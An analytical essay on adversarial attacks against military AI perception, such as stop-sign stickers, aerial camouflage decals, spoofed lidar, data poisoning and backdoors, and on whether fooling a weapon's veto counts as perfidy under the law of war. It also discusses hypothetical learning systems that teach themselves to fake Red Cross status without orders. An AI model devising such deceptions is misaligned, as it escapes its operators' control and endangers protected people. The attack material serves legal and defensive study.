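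In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built two road-sign classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other on German signs with American stop signs added. They put black and white stickers, arranged to resemble graffiti, on a real, full-size stop sign. The American model classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every photograph, from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from a car moving at up to 20 mph. The stickers designed for the other model made it misclassify the sign in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

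Both teams had full access to the models they set out to fool. Kwik writes that adversarial inputs require no access to the target system. That is true of displaying an input, but designing one is harder when nobody outside the enemy's army has seen the model, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their method would work on such a model. Access might come from a captured weapon, or from the code and data that Galliott and Scholz want states to share.

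### Naming an object and finding it

The stop-sign results started a dispute about what kind of system the stickers had fooled. A classifier gives a picture a label, while a detector searches a whole scene, draws boxes around the relevant objects and labels each one. A weapon that checks a street for ambulances needs a detector, because an ambulance would be only part of the scene.

Eykholt's team had cropped each picture by hand before giving it to the classifier. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the team's photographs and videos. Both detectors recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones.

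They suggested several reasons for the difference. Careful cropping and resizing make a sign look much the same from any distance or angle, so the pattern has to work across less variation. A detector places its boxes less exactly, so the pattern shifts inside them. The classifiers had also worked with images of 32 by 32 pixels, in which an attacker may need to change fewer pixels to cause a mistake.

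Eykholt's team later cropped the pictures more loosely and at random. The stickers then produced the intended label an average of 70% of the time for the American model and 60% for the other, which supports the view that the boxes matter. The models still gave a wrong answer of some kind 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

Lu and colleagues had claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. That soon changed, with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* in December 2017. *ShapeShifter* (2018) reported altered stop signs that fooled an off-the-shelf version of Faster R-CNN, though a person would probably notice the changes. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that attacks on detectors need large alterations, partly so that the camera can pick them up.

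*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questioned whether anyone would go to the trouble of using adversarial inputs. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Similarly, someone who wants a weapon to detect an ambulance can paint a red cross on a vehicle. Adversarial inputs would mainly appeal to an opponent who did not want to be seen misusing an emblem, or who wanted the weapon to detect something that is hard to fake with paint, such as a crowd.

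### Hiding an object and creating one

A pattern on a truck may save it from attack by hiding it or by making it look like an ambulance, but only the ambulance pattern triggers the weapon's veto on firing at protected objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports tests of both kinds of effect with road signs. In a "disappearance attack", a poster or stickers made a detector ignore a real stop sign. In a "creation attack", inconspicuous stickers made it detect stop signs that did not exist.

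According to the 2022 survey, researchers used road markings to make a commercial system, Tesla's Autopilot, follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. A veto triggered by a false ambulance would fail in a similar way, by responding to something that is not there. But the lane was a simple shape marked on the ground in front of the car, while a drone would view a false ambulance from a distance and from changing angles.

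A pattern that makes the ethical governor's identification of a combatant less certain can still cause the weapon to hold fire, just as hiding his rifle under a coat can, even though the weapon has detected nothing protected. The same pattern would not stop an attack under MinAI, which aborts only when it detects something on its list of protected people and objects.

Patterns that hide people from a detector could also defeat a veto meant to stop a weapon from firing on civilians. If a civilian's shirt hid him from the detector, the weapon could fire at a target beside him without counting him. An opponent who wanted the attacker to kill civilians might hand out such shirts.

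### What recent tests from the air have shown

Recent work on aerial detection is mostly about hiding from detectors. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that attacks on vehicle detectors matter greatly to armed forces, and its examples are camouflage meant to defeat detection. *VFACamou* (2026) applies the idea to clothing that would conceal soldiers from drones, and reports significantly lower detection rates on several detectors.

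Much of the physical testing uses scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 model cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used a 1:18 model and found that its camouflage worked less well than in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns with three real cars. They filmed a side street from about 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at about 60 metres, and measured a detector's confidence that it had found a vehicle. The patterns cut its average confidence by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. The position that worked best on a computer cut confidence by 86% there, but outdoors it cut confidence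 by only 57% for one car and 25% for another.

This is the best evidence here that such patterns can work on real vehicles seen from above, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. They also report how far the detector's confidence fell outdoors, not how often it missed the car. A fall to 20% would probably hide the car, but a fall to 75% might not. In their computer tests, even patches without an optimised pattern cut confidence by 16% to 29% in images without added weather effects, so part of the outdoor drop may come from putting any printed sheet on or near a car.

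Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, examined that last possibility by comparing their optimised decals with ordinary ones of the same size in simulation. Against four detectors, the optimised decals had an advantage of at most 2.6 percentage points. They did better against some models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel, but the effect faded with height. One such model missed 69% of the vehicles it would otherwise have found at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

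The group then printed a decal and photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the vehicle. This sample was too small to show whether the decal had lost its effect, because the simulation had predicted a success rate of only 12.1%. At that rate, 21 independent trials would still have about a 7% chance of producing no successes. The results rule out only rates above 13.3% at the 95% confidence level. The group warns against applying the figure to full-size vehicles outdoors.

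Earlier studies that Shrestha and colleagues cite also disagree. One team installed patterns on and near real cars and found that an attack that worked on a computer also worked in the physical world. Another concluded that attacks on overhead detection were substantially harder than previous work had suggested. Together, these studies suggest that printed patterns can weaken detection from low altitude when the attacker knows the model, but that success on a computer does not reliably predict success outdoors. None of the studies tested whether a truck could pass for an ambulance.

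### A pedestrian who was not there

A weapon may combine a camera with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) shows that systems with several sensors can still be fooled. In a 2021 experiment, 3D-printed objects escaped detection by every camera-lidar system tested. In 2022, another team used false lidar signals to compromise all eight perception algorithms it tested, some of which also used a camera. In a 2024 study, researchers used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar at once.

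*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars that also includes its own experiment, describes an attack closer to faking a civilian. Researchers inserted a fake pedestrian into both the camera image and the lidar data of a system that combines the two. Agreement between the sensors gave no protection, because the fake pedestrian appeared in both.

However, the researchers altered the data directly. They did not build equipment to produce the same readings at a distance, and they do not claim that an attacker could do so in all conditions. Their experiment shows that a combined system may detect a person who is not there if the false signals reach it. To stop a moving drone, an opponent would still have to deliver those signals from the ground, in changing light, and keep them consistent long enough to affect its decision.

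### Kwik's six uses in war

In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik lists six reasons a fighting force might want to deceive an enemy's AI. All his examples are hypothetical. In the most elaborate, based on the turtle experiment, a market vendor hands out turtle figurines, and the occupying army's sentry guns mistake the villagers carrying them for armed fighters and kill dozens.

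| Purpose | Kwik's example | Effect on a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Hide forces | Patches on uniforms make soldiers invisible to an autonomous tank | Does not trigger it |
| Gain legal immunity | Sunglasses make the tank misread soldiers as Red Cross staff | Triggers it |
| Cause friendly fire | A poisoned tank mistakes its own side's tanks for the enemy's | Does not trigger it |
| Turn violence on civilians | Turtle figurines make villagers look armed | Defeats it, because the guns fire |
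| Exploit targeting rules | A surveillance system detects dozens of civilians who are not there | Triggers it if the software counts civilians |
| Destroy trust in the system | Unexplained errors lead the owner to withdraw it | Removes it along with the weapon |

The sunglasses would let soldiers walk up to the tank and destroy or capture it, so the trick could be used to attack as well as to escape. It would be useful against either the governor or MinAI if the software treated Red Cross staff as protected.

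The imaginary crowd would affect only a system that weighs harm to civilians, and MinAI does not. If a system vetoed any attack expected to kill more than five civilians, six false readings beside a rocket launcher would block the attack just as six hostages would. The commander would not have to force anyone into danger. But if the attack went ahead anyway, he would have no dead civilians to show on television, and Schmitt thinks most users of shields want that publicity.

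Kwik expects these specific errors to be harder to produce than simple invisibility. A soldier who wants to disappear can accept any label except "soldier", while the imaginary crowd works only if the system detects protected people. The early experiments support this. The classifier mislabelled the baseball in 90% of photographs but gave the intended label, espresso, in only 59%. The American model mislabelled loosely cropped stop signs 90% of the time and gave the intended label in 70% of cases.

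The gap depends on how many labels the system has. A model trained on hundreds of everyday objects can be wrong in hundreds of ways, most of them useless to someone who wants to be classified as protected. If a weapon sorts everyone it detects into "combatant" and "civilian", it will label any soldier it fails to recognise as a combatant a civilian. A designer might build the system this way to protect people in doubtful cases, but that would also make spoofing easier.

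The opponent would also have trouble checking whether the spoofing worked. Kwik points out that the opponent usually cannot see the label the system assigns. He sees only that his soldiers were not shot, which could mean that the system classified them as Red Cross staff, failed to detect them or held fire for some other reason.

Kwik does not document a battlefield case in which spoofing triggered a veto. His evidence from the war in Ukraine is about hiding from sensors. Ukraine built an acoustic system to locate low-flying Russian drones, Russia muffled the drones, and Ukraine adjusted its detection algorithms. This supports his expectation that armies will adapt to AI as they adapt to other technology, but it does not show that anyone has made a weapon detect a civilian where there was none. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside, because an observer would see only a weapon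 that did not fire. There may also be few weapons in service that have such a veto.

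## How the law treats deception of a machine

If no person is watching a drone's video, a soldier whose patch makes the drone classify him as a medic may not have deceived anyone. Perfidy under Article 37 requires inviting an adversary to believe in a legal protection, and lawyers disagree about whether software can hold such a belief. If it cannot, an army could use false signals to trigger a weapon's automatic veto on firing, then kill the soldiers behind the weapon, without committing perfidy.

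### The case for requiring a deceived person

Sean Price, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, argues in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020) that perfidy requires a deceived human. He imagines an enemy that sends American officials' pacemakers malware disguised as an update from the manufacturer. The pacemakers install it and some officials die. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about a case like this. Most thought it was perfidy, but Price sides with the minority. In *Scenario 15*, a training case from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), hackers kill a commander through his insulin pump, and the case leaves the question open for the same reason.

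Price relies mainly on the wording of the rule. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and nobody can kill or injure a computer, so an adversary must be a person or a group of people. The American rule for military commissions and the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price adds that software has no beliefs. The pacemaker accepted the malware because the malware met certain conditions. A programmer could make the device record that it had accepted the update "due to civilian, non-combatant status", but that would not change how the device works.

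Price also thinks it would be unwise to extend the rule to computers. Soldiers may lawfully use the enemy's passwords because armies are legally expected to guard them, and he would expect armies to guard their computer systems too. Almost all of cyberspace is civilian, so malware has to resemble civilian code to stay hidden. He predicts that states would ignore a rule against this.

These arguments fit a pacemaker better than a weapon that can veto a strike. A pacemaker contains no rule about protected status, whereas the ethical governor rejects a strike that would damage a hospital because its designers coded in a legal duty to reject such strikes. The comparison with passwords is also weaker. An army can change a stolen password overnight, but Price points out that flags and emblems cannot work if armies conceal them or keep changing them. His argument from the wording is stronger because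 it applies to any machine.

Price considers a sticker that an autonomous weapon reads as a red cross but that people cannot see as one. He accepts that armies might abandon such weapons, or relax their standards, if the enemy could lawfully exploit them. He proposes widening the ban on misusing emblems to cover images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. But the wider ban would not cover a sticker that made a soldier look like an ordinary civilian, because civilians have no emblem.

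Boothby (2025), a retired Royal Air Force lawyer who wrote the book *AI Warfare and the Law*, describes an enemy who uses a white flag to stop a weapon programmed to respect it, then attacks the people the weapon was guarding. Velenczei (2025), who discusses this scenario in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, agrees that the enemy is inviting confidence but doubts that a weapon can form the belief that Article 37 requires. She concludes that deceiving an autonomous system in the legal sense is barely possible, if at all, under current understandings of the law.

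In 2024 Kwik also preferred to read "adversary" as meaning a human, but two years later he and Velenczei joined Samuel White in defending the opposite view.

### The functional reading

In their Lieber Institute article of June 2026, White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that a system relies on a signal if it classifies something as protected and therefore withholds an otherwise lawful attack, whether or not the system believes anything. On this reading, a party commits perfidy if it simulates a protected signal to make the enemy's system withhold its attack, then exploits this to harm people. The intention must still belong to the people who designed or directed the deception.

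White, Kwik and Velenczei argue mainly from the purpose of the rule, which is to keep protective signals reliable. The rule would do little to achieve this if an army could escape it by deceiving enemy software instead of enemy soldiers. They also warn that if such deception were legal, states would have a reason to build systems that disregard protective signals.

Boothby observes that machines might be harder to deceive than people, since they feel no fear and are not moved by the sight of a wounded man. Other writers see some force in this, but reply that the enemy would be exploiting the machine's consistency in following rules, which does not depend on emotion.

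A possible compromise in Kwik's earlier article is to treat the system as an extension of its owner's will, so that the owner is the one deceived. This brings a human back into Article 37, but only weakly, because a commander who is asleep when the convoy passes believes nothing about it. He may have trusted the software when he switched it on, but the enemy did not invite that trust.

The wording of Article 37 remains the main obstacle to the functional reading. A rule's purpose can help lawyers choose between two meanings of a word, but it is a stretch to say that a classifier has been led to believe something. Even if a state breached the article on this reading, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would have trouble convicting the officer responsible, because the Elements of Crimes refer to the confidence or belief of persons.

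The older Hague Regulations of 1907 avoid part of this difficulty because they forbid killing or wounding "treacherously" and do not mention belief. Henderson and colleagues note that these regulations remain the treaty rule for states outside the Protocol, such as the United States. Price admits that "treacherously" is broad enough to cover deceiving a computer, but he finds it too vague to settle the question. He thinks states have not used cyber operations in war often enough for custom to clarify it.

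### The unmanned convoy and three variations

The carriers in White, Kwik and Velenczei's convoy are unmanned, and their loitering munitions kill some of the defenders. If perfidy requires a deceived human, this attack is not perfidy, because no person mistook the convoy for an ambulance column. On the functional reading, which does not require a deceived human, it is perfidy. If the munitions had destroyed only empty vehicles, Article 37 would not apply on either reading, though the false transponder codes might still break Article 38.

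Suppose an officer has to approve the refusal to fire. She sees the label "medical", lets the convoy pass and dies when the munitions arrive. Because a person believed that the law protected the convoy, the attack can be perfidy on either reading. Kwik and Velenczei both found this kind of case easier, even when they doubted that software could be deceived. But if the officer's screen showed only "do not engage", she may have trusted the system without forming any view about legal protection.

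The attacker did the same thing in both versions, which differ only in how the defenders arranged their work. Price's pacemaker example raises the same difficulty. He would call the attack perfidy if the owner had to accept the false update on a phone, but not if the pacemaker accepted updates automatically, even if the malware had first switched it to automatic updates. An attacker could therefore avoid a charge of perfidy by bypassing the person he would otherwise have had to deceive.

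Price considers this the strongest objection to his position. He replies that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and that deception is what makes perfidy an offence, since the enemy may lawfully kill combatants anyway. This answer is consistent, but it would have an odd effect. Armies whose weapons hold fire to protect civilians would need a person in the decision to keep the protection of Article 37, even if that person approved hundreds of refusals a day without checking them.

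Deceiving a person is perfidy only if the deception concerns protection under the law of war. In another incident in the CCDCOE case, hackers swap the two sides' symbols in an army's tracking system. The army's pilots then suspend an air strike because the data conflict with what their ground controller told them, and their own troops suffer heavy casualties. The pilots were deceived, but not about legal protection, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from their own side. A convoy that imitated the defenders' trucks would fall outside Article 37 for the same reason, whether it deceived an officer or a classifier.

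White, Kwik and Velenczei also discuss a second variation, in which the convoy transmits a signal that sounds like random noise to people but leads the classifier to label the convoy as medical. If perfidy requires a deceived human, this can be perfidy only if someone reads the label. Even then, it would be strange to say that the attacker invited that person's confidence with a signal the person could not understand. White, Kwik and Velenczei regard the noise as similar to a false emblem if the attacker designed it to obtain protection and then exploited that protection.

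Their argument from purpose is weaker for the noise than for the transponder codes. Real ambulances might use the codes, so they could lose protection if the enemy stops trusting those codes. No ambulance transmits the noise, and engineers could in principle teach the classifier to reject it without affecting anything that ambulances rely on. If the engineers cannot do this and instead give less weight to every "medical" label, real ambulances lose protection too. The co-authors accept that with signals like these it may be harder to tell perfidy from a lawful ruse or ordinary electronic warfare.

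In a third variation, the attacker knows that a trick works but not why. Suppose a unit notices that trucks under a certain patterned tarpaulin always get past a weapon, and uses them to bring an assault team close. The weapon may be classifying the trucks as ambulances, or it may not be detecting them. If the unit only wants to go unseen, it has the same intention as soldiers who use camouflage. That is not perfidy, which on both readings requires an intention to betray trust in the law. Kwik similarly argues that intent to abuse the law is easier to establish when someone knowingly produces a protected label.

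The unit's legal position would change if it captured one of the weapons and found from the log that the weapon had labelled the tarpaulins "ambulance". If the unit kept using them, it would knowingly be making a false claim to protection, even if nobody could explain which part of the pattern produced the label.

### A crowd that is not there

In one version of Kwik's hypothetical about an imaginary crowd, a weapon cancels its strike on a military compound because it wrongly detects dozens of civilians on the empty roof.

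His first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because the ban is meant to keep civilians out of danger and nobody is on the roof. Article 51(7) supports him, since its wording concerns the presence and movements of civilians. He compares the trick to a rumour that dozens of civilians live in the empty rooms beside an arms depot. If the attacker believes the rumour without checking, it is hard to see whom the defender has used as a shield.

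Kwik accepts that the other side has reasonable arguments. A false crowd stops an attack the same way a real one does, by making the expected civilian harm look excessive to an attacker who obeys the law. It also gives the attacker a reason to doubt the next crowd, which may be real.

Similar arguments support the functional reading of perfidy, but they are weaker for human shielding. A false signal can damage the trust in legal signals that the ban on perfidy protects, even if only software receives it. The ban on shielding protects people whom a commander would otherwise put in danger, and a simulated crowd endangers nobody. A lawyer could therefore accept the functional reading of perfidy and still deny that simulating a crowd is human shielding.

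The force may not have broken any other rule. Simulating civilians could amount to perfidy if the force used the pause to kill enemy soldiers, at least on the functional reading. If the false crowd only protects the compound, Article 37 does not apply, and neither does Article 38 unless the force also misuses an emblem. A commander could then protect the compound with six false readings, although using six hostages for the same purpose would be a war crime. This result has some merit, because a law that treated the two alike would give him no legal reason to choose false readings over hostages.

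False data can also bring real civilians into danger. In a third incident in the CCDCOE case, hackers take over a Red Cross phone app and announce that aid is available beside a bridge. Thousands of people come and block the enemy's reinforcements for several hours. Under the CCDCOE analysis, this is not perfidy, because the hackers deceive civilians rather than the enemy, but the use of the Red Cross name is arguably illegal. The trick looks much more like shielding than the crowd on the roof does, because the hackers direct the movements of real civilians.

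### Who answers for civilians killed by a spoofed weapon

If a sentry gun shoots villagers because of a pattern the enemy gave them, each side could call the other the attacker. The label matters because only the attacker has to assess proportionality and take precautions such as checking the target. The other side has more general duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians.

Countermeasures are usually lawful ruses, and the party that fires remains the attacker. If misdirection makes a bomb miss and hit a house, for example, the side that dropped the bomb has still carried out the attack. Like computer code, a printed pattern is not violent in itself, and lawyers had already had to decide when cyber operations count as attacks. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as an attack if death, injury or damage is reasonably foreseeable. Kwik applies the same idea to countermeasures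 against AI.

| What the opponent wants the weapon to do | Is the countermeasure an attack, in Kwik's framework? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything except the opponent's forces | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make mistakes of any kind | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Spare the opponent's forces | No, unless serious interference with the owner's military operations is enough |

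Kwik would hold an opponent who interferes with a weapon responsible for foreseeable harm as well as intended harm, because the weapon's owner often cannot detect the pattern in time and somebody has to protect the civilians. This goes further than the Oslo Manual, another expert guide, published in 2020. As Kwik describes it, the manual assigns an attacker's responsibilities to someone who interferes with a weapon to choose its targets, or who intends it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. Someone who only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate may breach other duties but does not become the attacker. Boothby likewise excuses a "parry", which diverts violence from its intended target without selecting a new one.

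In one of Kwik's examples, which resembles the turtle figurines, a force hands out bags at a market with a pattern that makes an enemy gun fire on the people carrying them. If the force wants villagers to die so that the population turns against the gun's owner, it is attacking civilians, which may be a war crime. If it instead wants the gun to waste ammunition while its soldiers advance, and doesn't care what the gun hits, Boothby might call that a parry. In Kwik's framework it is still an attack, because anyone who hands out such bags in a market can foresee that civilians will be shot.

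In another example, an opponent poisons a weapon a month before its owner plans to use it, making it quicker to fire. The owner might send the weapon to an empty plain or to a city, and has a month to test it first. Kwik thinks the harm is too uncertain to count as foreseeable, so the poisoning is not an attack, although it may breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is much more likely to count as an attack, because the opponent can choose when and where to trigger the error.

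Triggering a veto will usually fall in the last row of the table, because it makes the weapon less violent. But suppose that poisoning a veto to spare anyone in sunglasses also made the model worse at recognising civilians who aren't wearing them. If the opponent could foresee this, the poisoning would be an attack by the logic of Kwik's framework, even though the opponent only wanted to save his own soldiers.

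The weapon's owner keeps its duties even when the opponent is the attacker. It must monitor the weapon and step in if civilians are in unexpected danger, but Kwik limits the owner's responsibility to tricks that it could foresee and identify. An owner that recklessly approved a model trained on unsafe data would be less excusable than one that took every reasonable precaution but missed a sophisticated backdoor.

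Kwik admits that an opponent's state of mind is hard to prove. He would infer it from the technology. For example, a backdoor that makes a weapon fire on civilians at a chosen moment would be strong evidence of intent. The opponent can remove a printed pattern after it has deceived the weapon, which may leave the weapon's owner with the only records. But the owner has reasons to blame the enemy for a shot that killed civilians, so investigators would need to examine the records themselves.

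### Tactics that nobody ordered

A system that learns by trial and error might discover how to fake protected status without anyone telling it to. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, examine this possibility in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). They imagine software whose goal is to minimise successful cyberattacks on a military network. The software finds in past data that attackers strike the ICRC's systems less often, so it disguises the network as an ICRC system. The case is hypothetical, but Kwik and Wiese think it is feasible because such software can already deploy decoys that its designers did not specifically program.

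They conclude that the operators' failure to foresee the trick probably makes no legal difference. The ban on misusing protective emblems is absolute, so the misuse is a breach even if it deceives nobody. For the same reason, it should not matter whether the attacker is a person or a program. It would seem lawful for the software to disguise the network as an ordinary civilian one, as long as the disguise was purely defensive.

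It is less clear what counts as an emblem on a network. A red cross displayed on a fake website fairly clearly counts, but lawyers disagree about internet addresses and metadata. Price reports that the Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree whether it is illegal to send an email that falsely appears to come from an icrc.org address.

Perfidy is harder to establish than misuse of an emblem because it requires intent. Suppose an army trains a swarm of attack drones to get close to their targets, and the drones learn to transmit medical codes. On their first mission, the codes trigger the enemy's veto on firing, and the drones kill 20 soldiers. The codes may break Article 38, but if nobody in the army expected the trick, it is hard to find anyone who intended to betray the enemy's trust. White, Kwik and Velenczei leave such cases out of their definition of perfidy, and they leave open what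 standard of foreseeability or recklessness should apply to people who deploy systems that can discover these tactics.

A state could also falsely claim that its drones had learned the trick by themselves. To test this, investigators would probably need access to the system and some knowledge of how its designers built it. The claim would be much less believable if the army had read the logs from a first mission and then sent the drones out again unchanged.

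## Making a veto harder to exploit, and what each measure costs

An opponent gains by painting a false red cross on a truck because the cross will probably make the weapon hold fire, the truck is valuable and paint is cheap. A designer can make a false signal less likely to work, reduce what the opponent gains when it does, or make it more expensive to produce. Most of these measures also put some people who are entitled to protection at risk, usually because they cannot pass the new test for it.

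### Checking a mark against Red Cross records

Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. If a drone detects a red cross on a warehouse and the Red Cross knows of no clinic there, the attacker has reason to look more closely. Galliott and Scholz add that the symbol is distinctive, so wide-area surveillance could watch for further attempts to misuse it. A false emblem could therefore draw attention to the warehouse.

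The check works best for permanent buildings. Ambulances move, and a field hospital may open in a school an hour after the front line shifts. The Red Cross may also have no record of an army's own medical units, because the army authorises them to use the emblem. If villagers paint a cross on their clinic and tell nobody, the clinic will fail the check just as a disguised depot would.

Records help only if they are current and the attacker acts on them. Outdated data apparently contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, point out that attackers have struck medical facilities even after receiving their GPS coordinates, citing the American air strikes that destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people. An opponent may also copy a genuine entry, like the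 imagined convoy whose digital signatures matched a registry of protected vehicles.

### Reacting only to what the planners did not expect

MinAI aborts an attack only if it detects a protected object that the planners did not expect at the target. For example, analysts might watch a truck with a red cross for a day, see men load shells into it and conclude that the cross is false. They can then order the strike and list the cross as expected, so the weapon will ignore it. This lets the people who had time to study the truck decide whether the cross is genuine.

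The opponent can respond by showing the emblem late. If the crew keep a tarpaulin with a red cross folded in the cab and unroll it when they hear a drone, the weapon detects an unexpected emblem and aborts. It would detect the same thing if a real ambulance drove into view, so a designer cannot close this loophole without giving up the protection MinAI is meant to provide.

The rule also removes a safeguard against the planners' own mistakes. If they take a working clinic for a disguised headquarters, they will list its red cross as expected, and the weapon will not react to it. Even if they are right about the building, a vague entry can endanger others. If the entry allows for "a red cross" anywhere in the target area, the weapon could ignore a real ambulance that parks beside the disguised headquarters. To prevent this, the planners would need to record how many marks they expect and where.

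Galliott and Scholz also consider an opponent who fires at the weapon's seeker, the sensor that guides it to the target. They argue that a humanitarian object would not defend itself like this, so the weapon no longer needs to hold fire. This would limit how far opponents could use the veto to protect themselves while attacking, but only after their first shot. It could also endanger real medics, who may lawfully carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A shot from behind an ambulance may come from someone who has nothing to do with its crew.

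MinAI's log of aborted attacks could expose repeated abuse, such as when the same truck has caused three aborted attacks in a week. But a munition that destroys itself after aborting has to transmit its log first. Hinck and colleagues warn that drones often have limited communications, so operators may never learn that a drone spared a target because of an emblem.

### Requiring several sensors to agree

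A printed pattern that makes a camera detect a crowd gives off no body heat, so a thermal sensor could expose it. Some munitions already combine sensors in this way when they choose targets. Hinck and colleagues describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches an area with infrared and radar sensors and attacks without an operator's confirmation. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match a target.

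A designer could apply a similar rule to the veto. In an invented example, each of three sensors correctly identifies a genuine protected object 90% of the time and mistakes a fake for a genuine one 30% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Sensors that must detect protection before the weapon holds fire | Genuine objects spared | Fakes spared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 66% |
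| Any two | 97% | 22% |
| All three | 73% | 3% |

Requiring two sensors looks like a good tradeoff here, but that depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If every fake that fools one sensor also fools the other two, the opponent succeeds 30% of the time under all three rules. Researchers have already used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar at once.

The rule could also make the weapon ignore genuine emblems. Hinck and colleagues note that people and cameras can see the conventional emblem only in visible light. They show two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, that are hard to tell apart except by the medics' small emblems. Radar would give much the same reading for both, so a weapon that needed a second sensor to confirm the red cross might fire on the medics.

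### A protective emblem for radar and radio

Hinck and colleagues, whose work the German defence ministry funded, propose a "cross-frequency" emblem that more kinds of sensors could detect. Under their scheme, a hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal with its position and a secure code. An approaching weapon finds its own position by GPS, then checks a database to see whether a protected facility is at the hospital's location and whether the code is authentic. If both checks succeed, the weapon sends a signal to a radio tag at the hospital. When the tag replies, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the area. The radar signal could reach a missile up to 30 seconds before impact.

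A painted cross would not satisfy this procedure. Neither would a copy of the hospital's signal broadcast from a depot elsewhere, because the database would have no hospital at that location. But the procedure suits only buildings. An ambulance has no fixed position to record, and medics on foot cannot carry a radar transmitter. A larger medical vehicle could carry one, but the enemy could detect it from far away. Hinck and colleagues therefore recommend short-range tags or visual emblems for mobile units, which leaves medics near the fighting with less protection than a hospital behind the lines.

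One proposal for people on foot is to put a radio tag on every handheld weapon and treat anyone without a tag as protected. Its proponents acknowledge that all countries would have to take part and fit tags to their existing weapons. Even then, a fighter could gain protection by taking the tag off his rifle.

Hinck and colleagues also propose software that recognises protected people by their posture, such as someone surrendering or lying injured. To make it harder to fool, its developers would train it against a second model that generates misleading images. They still think soldiers might discover which postures or movements the software treats as protected, and practise them.

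Digital certificates would make the electronic emblem harder to forge. A weapon could check that a trusted organisation had signed a hospital's certificate, as a browser does for a website. Hinck and colleagues suggest the ICRC as the central authority. They considered a blockchain, which needs no central authority, but found it complex and unable to settle political disputes over who should have an emblem. A certificate usually takes up one or two kilobytes, so it may not fit on a passive radio tag, which has no battery and holds about one kilobyte.

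The issuing authority could revoke a certificate, whereas nobody can recall a painted cross. It could also revoke every certificate held by a faction that cheats. A commander who misused one would then put his own side's ambulances at risk, which is a much stronger deterrent than the few dollars that paint costs. But the faction's medics and wounded would lose their electronic protection because of someone else's offence, although the law would still protect them. A weapon that cannot receive updates would also keep accepting revoked certificates.

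Hinck and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. People cannot see or photograph a false radio signal, so misuse is harder to document than with a painted cross. Someone could also jam a hospital's signal, and a weapon that relied on the signal would then have no sign that the hospital was protected.

### What a missing credential means

On the invented road with 100 ambulances and 900 military vehicles, 270 of which carried false marks, a vehicle that appeared marked had only a 26% chance of being an ambulance. Suppose 80 of the ambulances now carry valid electronic credentials. All 270 falsely marked vehicles transmit credentials they are not entitled to, and 5% of these, or 13 to 14, pass. Well-made digital signatures are extremely hard to forge, so in practice most of the credentials that pass would probably be stolen or ones the authority should never have issued.

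| What the weapon detects | Ambulances | Military vehicles | Chance that the vehicle is an ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential that passes | 80 | 13.5 | 86% |
| A mark but no credential that passes | 19 | 256 | 7% |
| Neither | 1 | 630 | under 1% |

A credential that passes is good evidence that a vehicle is an ambulance. Only about 2% of the vehicles without one, marked or not, are ambulances (20 ÷ 906.5), but those 20 are a fifth of the ambulances on the road. Their crews may belong to a small charity that never registered, or their transmitters may have broken.

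A weapon might be allowed to fire only when it calculates at least a 95% probability that a vehicle is military. If it checks only credentials, it calculates a probability of about 98% for any vehicle without one, so it may fire on all 20 ambulances that lack one, even though most display a visible red cross. If it also takes the mark into account, the probability for a marked vehicle without a credential is 93%, and it holds fire. That saves 19 of the 20 ambulances, but it also spares 256 military vehicles with false marks, which don't need a forged credential to avoid attack.

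The credential therefore stops cheats only if the weapon treats a missing credential as evidence against the vehicle, and this puts the 20 ambulances at risk.

Designers have a strong legal reason not to do this. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An ambulance is protected because of its medical work, and the emblem only makes that protection visible.

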